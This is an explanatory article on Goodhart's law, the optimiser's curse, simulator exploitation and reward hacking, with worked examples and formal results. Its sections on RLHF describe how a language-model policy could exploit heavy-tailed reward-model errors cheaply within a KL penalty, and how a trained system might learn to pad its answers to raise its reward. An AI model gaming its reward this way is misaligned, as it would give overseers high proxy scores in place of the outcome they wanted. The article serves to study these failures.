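# How Optimisers and Players Exploit Approximate Simulators and Proxy Objectives

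## Optimising a stand-in for the real objective

Engineers, economists and game players often cannot directly optimise what they care about. Trials on a real robot are slow and break parts, a central bank has no direct control over inflation, and no computer can play out every continuation of a chess game. They instead optimise a substitute that is easier to work with, such as a simulation, a statistical indicator, a score fitted to earlier judgements, or a smaller version of the game. This is routine and often works well. When it fails, the search is usually part of the cause, because a search guided only by the score selects strategies that score well through errors in the substitute along with those that are actually good.

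### A route planner that ignores turns

In an invented example of this failure, a route planner estimates journey times by adding up minutes of driving, but leaves out the minute a car loses at each turn. It compares three routes across a town.

| Route | Simulated time | Turns | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 min | 5 | 35 min |
| B | 28 min | 12 | 40 min |
| C | 26 min | 22 | 48 min |

The planner recommends C, which is the slowest of the three. A driver who takes it expects a 26-minute trip but spends 48 minutes, 13 more than on A.

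The driver's *true objective* is the real journey time. The simulated time is a *proxy*, a more easily obtained quantity that the planner optimises instead. The *optimiser* is whatever searches for a good proxy score. Here it only picks the smallest of three numbers, but it could also be an evolutionary algorithm, the training of a neural network or a search through chess moves. The *simulator* is the program that predicts the result of each action. This one is hand-written, because a programmer decided what to count. One fitted to recorded journeys would be a learned simulator, which researchers also call a world model.

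A route is a fixed list of roads. A *policy* is more general: a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation the driver might meet, such as "go straight on unless the road is blocked, and then turn left". A *reward* is the number that scores a single step, for instance minus one for each minute that passes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains policies by reward, the value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

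J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The same quantity has a second form, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses to compare faulty simulators with faulty rewards:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The sum runs over all situations s and actions a. F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. F depends on how the world responds to actions, which the simulator models. R depends on what the designer counts as good. A proxy can therefore be wrong both in predicting what will happen and in scoring it.

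The route planner predicts journey times incorrectly, but a planner can also predict correctly and score routes badly. Suppose a programmer adds the missing minutes, so that the planner now gives 35, 40 and 48 minutes and recommends A. Route A crosses a toll bridge, and this driver would gladly spend five more minutes to avoid the toll. Every prediction is now correct, but the advice is still bad because the planner scores routes only by time. The repairs also differ, because timing real journeys would have exposed the missing minutes but would not reveal that the driver minds paying the toll.

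### Overrated, stalled or harmful

Complaints about proxies often conflate three different outcomes. The route planner can produce any of them, depending on the number of turns in each route, with the driving times fixed at 30, 28 and 26 minutes. The planner looks at A, then B, then C, always keeping the route with the best simulated time. The number of routes it has compared is a crude measure of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard it has optimised the proxy.

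| Turns on A, B, C | True times | Effect of searching from A through to C |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 35, 33, 31 | C is overrated by 5 minutes and is still the best route |
| 5, 7, 9 | 35, 35, 35 | The simulated time improves and the true time does not |
| 5, 12, 22 | 35, 40, 48 | Each further route makes the true time worse |

An *overestimate* is the amount by which the chosen option's proxy score exceeds its true score. C is overestimated in all three rows, by 5, 9 and 22 minutes. A *plateau* occurs when further optimisation of the proxy no longer raises the true score, as in the middle row, and a *reversal* occurs when it lowers the true score, as in the last row.

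The practical response differs in each case. With a mere overestimate, the driver should add five minutes to the forecast and let the planner keep searching. At a plateau, further search wastes effort but does no other damage. Under a reversal, the driver would have done better with a planner that searched less.

Evidence of an overestimate is not evidence of a reversal. A driver who takes C and arrives late learns that C was overrated, but he cannot tell from that one journey which row of the table applies, because he does not know how long A would have taken. To establish a reversal, somebody has to measure the true scores of the options that a weaker search would have chosen, and those measurements usually take a lot of time or money.

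Much of the literature is imprecise about when optimising a proxy serves the intended goal and when it harms that goal, though formal work has begun to separate these cases. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe a recent effort to do so in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) grades the effect by strength without assuming any particular kind of learning algorithm.

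### Goodhart's law

The law in those titles comes from monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads like Goodhart's own recollection, each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relation to nominal incomes, and by 1975 the relation had broken down worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. The post is weak evidence for this history because it is unsigned, but its description of the law as a throwaway line agrees with what Goodhart told the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data*.

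The more familiar wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency, and neither statement includes a mechanism.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, proposed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined them more carefully in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, writing G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it.

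**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. If the proxy M equals the true objective G plus random noise, an option with a very high M probably has both high G and high noise. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whom Garrabrant puts at 6′3″. He adds that if nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest M is still the best choice, but the estimate of its value should be lowered.

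That reassurance depends on the distribution of the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model uses normally distributed noise, for which extreme errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) keeps the equation but changes the distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge merits, and M and G correlate negatively among the highest values of M. The mildest of the four mechanisms can then produce a reversal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the case with normal noise deserves Goodhart's name at all, because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, while an imperfect correlation leaves some error however one chooses. This objection is partly about words, but it matches the distinction between an overestimate and the two worse outcomes.

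**Extremal.** Very high proxy scores can occur in conditions where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation. It says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

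Garrabrant also gives a geometrical version, in which a reversal occurs without any change in the rules. The horizontal axis shows the proxy and the vertical axis shows the goal. The two are positively correlated, and all points must lie inside a large circle centred on the average. Because of the correlation, the rightmost of a handful of random points tends to be above average on the goal too. With an enormous number of points, the circle's boundary determines the choice instead, because the rightmost point lies almost at the circle's right-hand edge, where the goal has fallen back to its average.

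The hypothetical route planner fits best under extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a form of it in which a simplified model omits terms that are small in the observed cases, and selection then moves towards cases where those terms are large. For example, a planner can ignore turns without harm in a town of straight roads.

In the **causal** kind, an action can raise the proxy through a causal path that does not include the goal, or can change the relation between the two. Someone who wants to grow taller makes this error by practising basketball because tall people play it well. A planner who knows exactly how wind speed varies across a region may build many windmills in the windiest part and find that they have slowed the wind. Garrabrant's test for this kind is whether the problem disappears when one selects naturally occurring cases with a high proxy value instead of acting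 to raise the value.

Some published examples don't fit that test well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of reward models (networks trained on preferences to score an AI system's outputs), uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. But an optimiser that only picks among finished answers doesn't intervene on anything, so Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the error as regressional or extremal. The error becomes causal when training teaches the system to pad its answers. The 2022 paper partly acknowledges this, since it treats the causal kind as a generalisation of the regressional one and expects the two to look alike in its experiments.

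**Adversarial.** Other agents with their own goals learn what the proxy is and act on it. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more of them than before. Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original observation, where the agents were people and firms responding to a policy.

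Gaming can do less damage than it did in the cobra story. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who face a published scoring formula, such as a credit score, and can inflate the inputs at a known cost. Suppose one input has coefficient b, and inflating it by a costs the applicant ca²/2. The applicant gains ba in score, so the best choice is a = b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. This rise is the same for everyone, so the ranking of applicants does not change, and the statistician can recover the honest scores by subtracting b²/c from every prediction. Each applicant has still spent b²/(2c) on a manipulation that gains nothing. If the cost depends instead on the size of the inflation relative to the honest input, applicants with larger inputs inflate more, and the statistician has to lower the coefficient. Gaming produced a uniform overestimate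 in the credit score and a reversal in the cobra story, so the mechanism alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

### How the names arose

Several research communities encountered the problem separately and named it after the part that troubled them. Roboticists were using the term "reality gap" by 1995, when Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey published *Noise and the reality gap*. Evolutionary robotics breeds control programs by trial and selection, often in simulation, and its practitioners already knew that naive simulations misled them. Jakobi and colleagues built a detailed simulation of a small two-wheeled robot to test whether careful validation and a proper treatment of noise would solve this. Later writers call the reality gap the "sim-to-real gap".

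The term "model bias" comes from work on learned simulators. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) called it one of the key problems of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how its surroundings behave and then uses what it has learned to plan. They addressed it by including the model's uncertainty in the planning. The term "exploiting" came from a related line of work. According to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Jeff Schneider used the verb in a 1996 control paper, and researchers used it again in 2018 to describe policies that exploited regions where a learned model had little data. The phrase "model exploitation" came into use after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Model exploitation occurs when an optimiser uses a simulator's errors to reach a high simulated score that the real system does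 not give.

"Reward hacking" is the corresponding term for faults in the scoring. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in terms of two reward functions that rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The 2026 paper extends this definition to pairs of simulators.

That paper calls such a pair of simulators "exploitable", which can be confusing because game theorists have long used *exploitability* to mean how much a perfectly informed opponent can gain when a player departs from equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If each round is worth one point, a player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. No simulator is involved, and both players know the rules. A player can also have zero exploitability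 in a simplified game but high exploitability in the real one. This is one reason to keep "exploitability" for games and to say "model exploitation" when the fault lies in a simulator.

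## Why the best-scoring option is usually overrated

The route planner made a consistent mistake, leaving out the turns on every route. Overestimates arise even without a consistent mistake. Suppose a company's analysts make unbiased estimates of the value of several projects, meaning that their errors for any one project would average zero over many repeated estimates. The company funds the project with the highest estimate. On average, that project is worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to come out highest if the analysts have overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. The firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

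The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in one line. Write V for an option's true value and U for its score. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a scored at least as high as b. The scores are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and its average is positive if the errors ever change the choice.

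The size of the overestimate depends on how many options are compared and how similar they are. Smith and Winkler took options of equal true value and gave their scores independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring option was overestimated by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is largest when the options are equal, because errors alone determine which one scores highest. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, but a reader found a fault in the simulation. The correction, Smith and Winkler (2007), showed that the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported as the true values spread apart.

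The best-scoring option is overrated less when the options share the same errors. Suppose two equally good options each get a score that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overrated by half a point on average. If both scores always have the same error, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average. For example, estimates for rival plans to develop an oil field may all use the same guess about how much oil is there, and a mistake in that guess doesn't favour any plan.

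Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the forecast and not necessarily the decision. However, averaging over many decisions does not remove the bias. If a planner picks the higher-scoring of two actions in each of a hundred situations, the scores of the chosen actions are biased upward, and so is their average.

### The best of a thousand

When the options were all equal, there was nothing to gain from searching. In this example their true values differ, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent normal error X with the same mean and standard deviation. The optimiser scores 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score.

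Suppose each of 1,000 options is scored by its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. True value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.29, whereas choosing by true value would have yielded an option worth 3.24 on average.

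When the two standard deviations differ, the credit divides in proportion to the variances:

E[V | U = m] = m × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the true values and σₑ that of the errors. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*, because it pulls each score towards the average, which is zero here. The same arithmetic gives the results for searches of other sizes:

| Options compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | True value of the best option |
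|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the search grows, both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen option increase. At every search size, the optimiser keeps about 71% of what a perfect search would have gained. Errors of this kind waste effort and inflate forecasts, but they don't make the true value level off or fall. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

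This conclusion depends heavily on the normal distribution, whose probabilities fall so fast that fewer than 1% of draws above four standard deviations also exceed five. A very large error is therefore much rarer than a fairly large error combined with a fairly large true value, so the highest scores tend to come from that combination.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A hypothetical simulator scores options perfectly, except that one option in a thousand triggers a bug. The bug adds a random amount between zero and a million points, whatever the option's true value. True values are distributed as before.

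| Options compared | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A large search can pick a worse option than a small one, even when the scoring errors are unrelated to the options' merits. A small search usually misses the bug and benefits from the accurate scores. A large search almost always finds it and picks the option with the largest bonus, whose true value is no better than average.

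Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. An error X is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, and the normal distribution does not. Their model of optimisation is to draw options at random and keep only those with scores of at least t, so that raising t means searching harder. The theorem has four conditions:

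- The error X and the true value V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X, then Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. In other words, a huge sum nearly always comes from one huge term.
- The tail of V is thinner than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

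Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. When the threshold is high enough, the selected options are worth about as much, on average, as options picked at random.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a higher true value barely improves an option's chance of passing a high threshold. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 1,000. An option worth 2 needs an error of 998 and an option worth 0 needs an error of 1,000, so the better option is only 0.6% more likely to pass. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, and the threshold were just 10, the better option would be about 80 million times more likely to pass.

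The rest of the proof rules out other ways of reaching the threshold t. A moderately large V could combine with a moderately large X, but those two unusual events together are less likely than one huge error. V could also reach t almost by itself. Such options would be worth about t each, so they could raise the average even if they were rare. The fourth condition therefore requires a gap of more than a factor of t.

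For very thin-tailed errors, the result is the opposite. If Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors, and V is independent of X and has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. When both X and V have heavy tails, the heavier tail determines the result.

Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic" to mean only that an outcome is no better than not optimising at all. When errors are independent, true value may rise under mild selection and then fall back to the unoptimised average, but it cannot fall below that.

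Even well-behaved errors can mislead selection if they are not independent of the true value, V. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal and the score is exact except for mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1. Their scores carry normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero for every option, yet under hard selection nearly all the winners are mediocre. The paper gives the limiting true value of the winners as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the least noise to reach a high score. Either way, the true value levels off however hard one selects.

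Independence is probably the assumption least likely to hold in practice. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the extremal case of a world with more dolls than people, where smiles on human-looking faces no longer indicate happy people as they ordinarily do. A search that reaches such a world runs into systematic error, which the noise model does not describe.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

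Developers of language models often try to limit this kind of failure by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The training objective is E[U] − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new output distribution P has moved from the base distribution Q:

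KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy raises the probability of exceeding a huge reward t to c/t, for a fixed number c, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1 / Pr(U > t)), where Pr(U > t) is the base model's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

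Suppose the base model's reward U has Pr(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Its reward then exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that exceeds one million once in 100,000 outputs gains 15 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require more than 110 nats.

A policy this close to the base model behaves almost identically to it, so if true value has a light tail, the policy's average true value hardly changes, even though its reward can be enormous. When errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty works as intended, and weakening it lets true value rise without limit, provided that true value is itself light-tailed and unbounded.

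This proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to make both reward and KL divergence grow. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because under that limit a model gains more reward by making rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

Their tests also found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were approximately normal. Random strings gave an ambiguous result. A search for adversarial strings found none that would give a policy much reward for the KL divergence required. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. Both models were small and the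 search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so these results are reassuring only about models of that type. They also imply that when reward models fail under optimisation, as they did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the cause is probably error that depends on the quality of the answer.

### Policies optimised on a finite set of scenarios

Simulators often include random factors, such as gusts of wind or uncertain friction, and nobody can average over every possibility. The usual method, which operations researchers call *sample average approximation*, is to draw n random scenarios and pick the policy with the best average score across them. Each policy's average is an unbiased estimate, so the optimiser's curse applies to the choice among policies.

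An invented example shows the exact size of the bias. A robot must hold out its hand where a ball will land. Landing points along a line have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the loss is the squared distance between the hand and the ball. Holding the hand at the true average landing point gives an average loss of 100 cm², the lowest any policy can achieve. The designers don't know that point, so they simulate n throws and place the hand at the average simulated landing point.

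| Simulated throws | Expected cost in simulation | Best possible cost | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 101 |

The simulated cost is too low by 100/n, because the hand's position suits the particular throws in the sample. The real cost is too high by the same amount, because that position is slightly wrong. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the gap between the simulated optimum and the true optimum the *simulation optimisation bias*. In terms of a score to be maximised, it is

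E[max over policies of the average score on n scenarios] − max over policies of the true expected score

The average bias is never negative, because the simulated winner scores at least as well in the sample as the truly best policy. It also cannot grow when the designers add a scenario. A policy's average score over n + 1 scenarios equals the average of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out one scenario at a time. A single policy must be used for all of those smaller sets, whereas separate searches could fit a different policy to each.

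In well-behaved problems the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for the ball. But *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports experiments in which the bias fell slowly and remained significant in large samples. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of an over-optimistic result does not vanish as the sample grows, even though the typical size of the error does.

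The simplest check is to score the chosen policy on fresh scenarios, but this leaves fewer to optimise on. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, but with a few large parts, each policy trains on less data and looks worse than the final one will be. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes that problem but requires a separate optimisation for each observation. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) instead derive a formula for the bias and subtract it. They tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, using it to choose how cautious the optimisation should be. The uncorrected average made the cost look too low and five-part cross-validation made it look too high, while the corrected figure was close enough to identify the best setting.

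Muratore and colleagues use fresh scenarios to decide when to stop training a robot. They train a candidate policy, train rivals on new random versions of the simulator, and measure by how much each rival beats the candidate on the rival's own scenarios. If the gap might be too large, they start again with more scenarios. All the scenarios come from one family of simulators, so this test misses any physical effect that the whole family leaves out.

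### Shrinking the scores before choosing

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the scores, the decision-maker specifies a probability distribution for the true values, called the prior, and another for the errors. Bayes' rule then turns each score into an expected true value, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest. In the best-of-1,000 case, this halves every score. The same option still wins, but its forecast value falls from 4.58 to an unbiased 2.29.

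Adjusting the scores with a prior removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the error model are right. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjusted scores are only new estimates, which should suffer from the same curse. They don't, because each adjusted score is the average true value given the original scores, so picking the largest uses no information that the adjustment hasn't already taken into account. The original scores are unbiased only for a given true value, which nobody knows when choosing.

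Shrinkage can change which option ranks first when some scores are less reliable than others. With a standard normal prior on true values, a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, but a score of 4 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, so the option with the higher raw score has the lower expected value.

The correction is only as good as its assumptions about the errors. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 in the best-of-1,000 case, when it is really 1, will forecast 3.67 and still be about 1.4 too high. Assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution does more damage. In the simulator with the bug, the formula for normally distributed errors cuts a bogus score of 800,000 to 400,000, and the option still wins. An analyst who knew how the bug behaves would ignore any score above about 6.3, because such a score is more likely to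 be bogus than real. The option chosen from 10,000 would then be worth about 3.85 instead of nothing.

Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from, and prefers the option that stays acceptable under the widest range of errors. Gelman's answer is hierarchical modelling, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. If the error is independent each time an option is scored, scoring every option twice gives an estimate of the error's variance. Subtracting that from the variance of the scores leaves the variance of the true values. But this calculation would count an error that recurs at every scoring, like the route planner's missing turns, as part of the true value, so shrinkage would not remove it.

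## When a proxy ranks two strategies the wrong way round

The route planner ranked route C above route A, although A was faster. In general, two measures of value, J₁ and J₂, have a *value inversion* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Usually J₁ is the true value and J₂ is the proxy's. When there is an inversion and the two differ only in their reward functions, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls that pair of functions "hackable". When there is an inversion and they differ only in their transition models, which give the probabilities of what follows each action, the pair of models is exploitable in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. If a proxy gives two policies the same score when one is really better, that tie does not count as an inversion.

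Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, because a plan with a higher score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic can get the order wrong, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rounding can also reverse a ranking. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a reward of 1 for each ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the two together.

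The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, with average scores of 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

### Why inversions are almost unavoidable

The coin toss is an example of a general theorem for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Two measures of value are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. A measure is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. A set of policies is *open* if any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions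 has an inversion. The 2026 paper proves the same for transition models. On such a set, a proxy has no inversions only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same value.

Considering only good policies does not rule out a wrong ranking, because the policies whose value is within any given positive margin of the best contain an open set. The same is true of the policies that, in every situation, take some action with at least 99% probability.

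The 2026 proof compares gradients. At any policy, the gradient of J₁ is the direction of change in action probabilities that raises J₁ fastest. If the gradients of J₁ and J₂ point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises J₁ and lowers J₂, so the policies before and after the change form an inversion. Avoiding inversions therefore requires the two gradients to point the same way throughout the open set. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, gradients that line up on a small region line up everywhere. J₁ and J₂ then rise and fall together over all policies, which makes them equivalent.

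Skalse and colleagues had an easier task because they changed only the reward. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts F(s, a) weighted by the rewards, so changing the reward changes only the weights. Their proof did not extend to changes in the transition model, which alter the visit counts nonlinearly.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues showed that if a designer considers only a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise, every reward function has a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and that reverses no ranking. A designer can find one by starting with an exact copy of the true reward and changing it gradually towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently, without reversing any ranking.

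*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the policies tie at the same moment and the proxy becomes trivial. The corrected theorem still shows only that a safe proxy exists. The construction starts from the true reward, which the designer usually cannot write down.

Transition models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two situations, each with two actions, only one of which earns a point. The rewarded action differs between the situations. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes the same action in both situations, so it earns a point in only one of them. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns a point at every step, the second earns nothing and the third falls in between. Every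 transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, with no ties. Rewards can take any value, but transition probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and they affect a policy's value only by changing how often each situation arises.

The paper misleadingly presents this counterexample as evidence that exploitation persists on finite sets. In the counterexample, a simulator can be completely wrong without misranking anything. The counterexample shows instead that some finite sets have no simulator that is imperfect in its rankings but still safe. The paper leaves open which finite sets do have one.

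### A safe planning horizon

These theorems count an inversion even if it involves a billionth of a point. The 2026 paper therefore also defines a version with a tolerance ε, which ignores an inversion unless both gaps exceed ε:

J₁(π) − J₁(π′) > ε and J₂(π′) − J₂(π) > ε

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no inversion of this size exists on any set of policies as long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than

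H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10. The tolerance ε is an amount of total discounted reward. The error δ is the largest *total variation distance* between the two transition models over all situations and actions. For one situation and action, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of next situations.

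For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

The formula comes from a known bound on how much a policy's value can differ between the two models. With an effective horizon of h, the difference is at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). If both gaps in an inversion exceed ε, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. H is the value of h at which the bound equals ε.

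No better formula is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns a point per step until it falls, and can walk on the left or right side of a path. The left side is safe and the right side carries a 1% risk of a fall at each step, but the simulator swaps the two. With a horizon of 11, walking on the right is worth 11 in the simulator and walking on the left is worth 10, while the true values are 10 for the right and 11 for the left. Both gaps are exactly 1, and any longer horizon makes them larger.

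Most simulators are wrong in less damaging ways. The paper includes two exploitable pairs of three-state models with a horizon of 10 and errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The formula allows inversions of up to 8.79 and 8.52 points, but the largest found were 0.66 and 4.35. The error δ is also a severe measure because it depends on the worst prediction, even one about a situation that no sensible policy reaches. If both the world and the simulator are deterministic, and the simulator once puts a robot in the square next to the correct one, δ equals 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε steps. The formula describes well how errors build up over time, but it gives no useful limit for a simulator of this kind.

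### How much an inversion matters

The theorems prove only that a misranked pair exists, not that the two policies differ much in true value or that an optimiser will ever move from the better one to the worse. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.999999 for the kitchen. Inversions exist because cleaning the attic with probability 0.9999995 outranks always cleaning the kitchen. But the best policy under this reward still cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants.

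If the proxy value of every policy is within e of its true value, the policy with the best proxy value is at most 2e worse than the truly best one. In the worst case, the chosen policy's proxy value is e too high and the best policy's is e too low. This bound depends on the error in total value, though, and small errors in the reward for each step can add up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy includes a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. The best policy under that proxy stays at the intermediate goal instead of going on to the final one.

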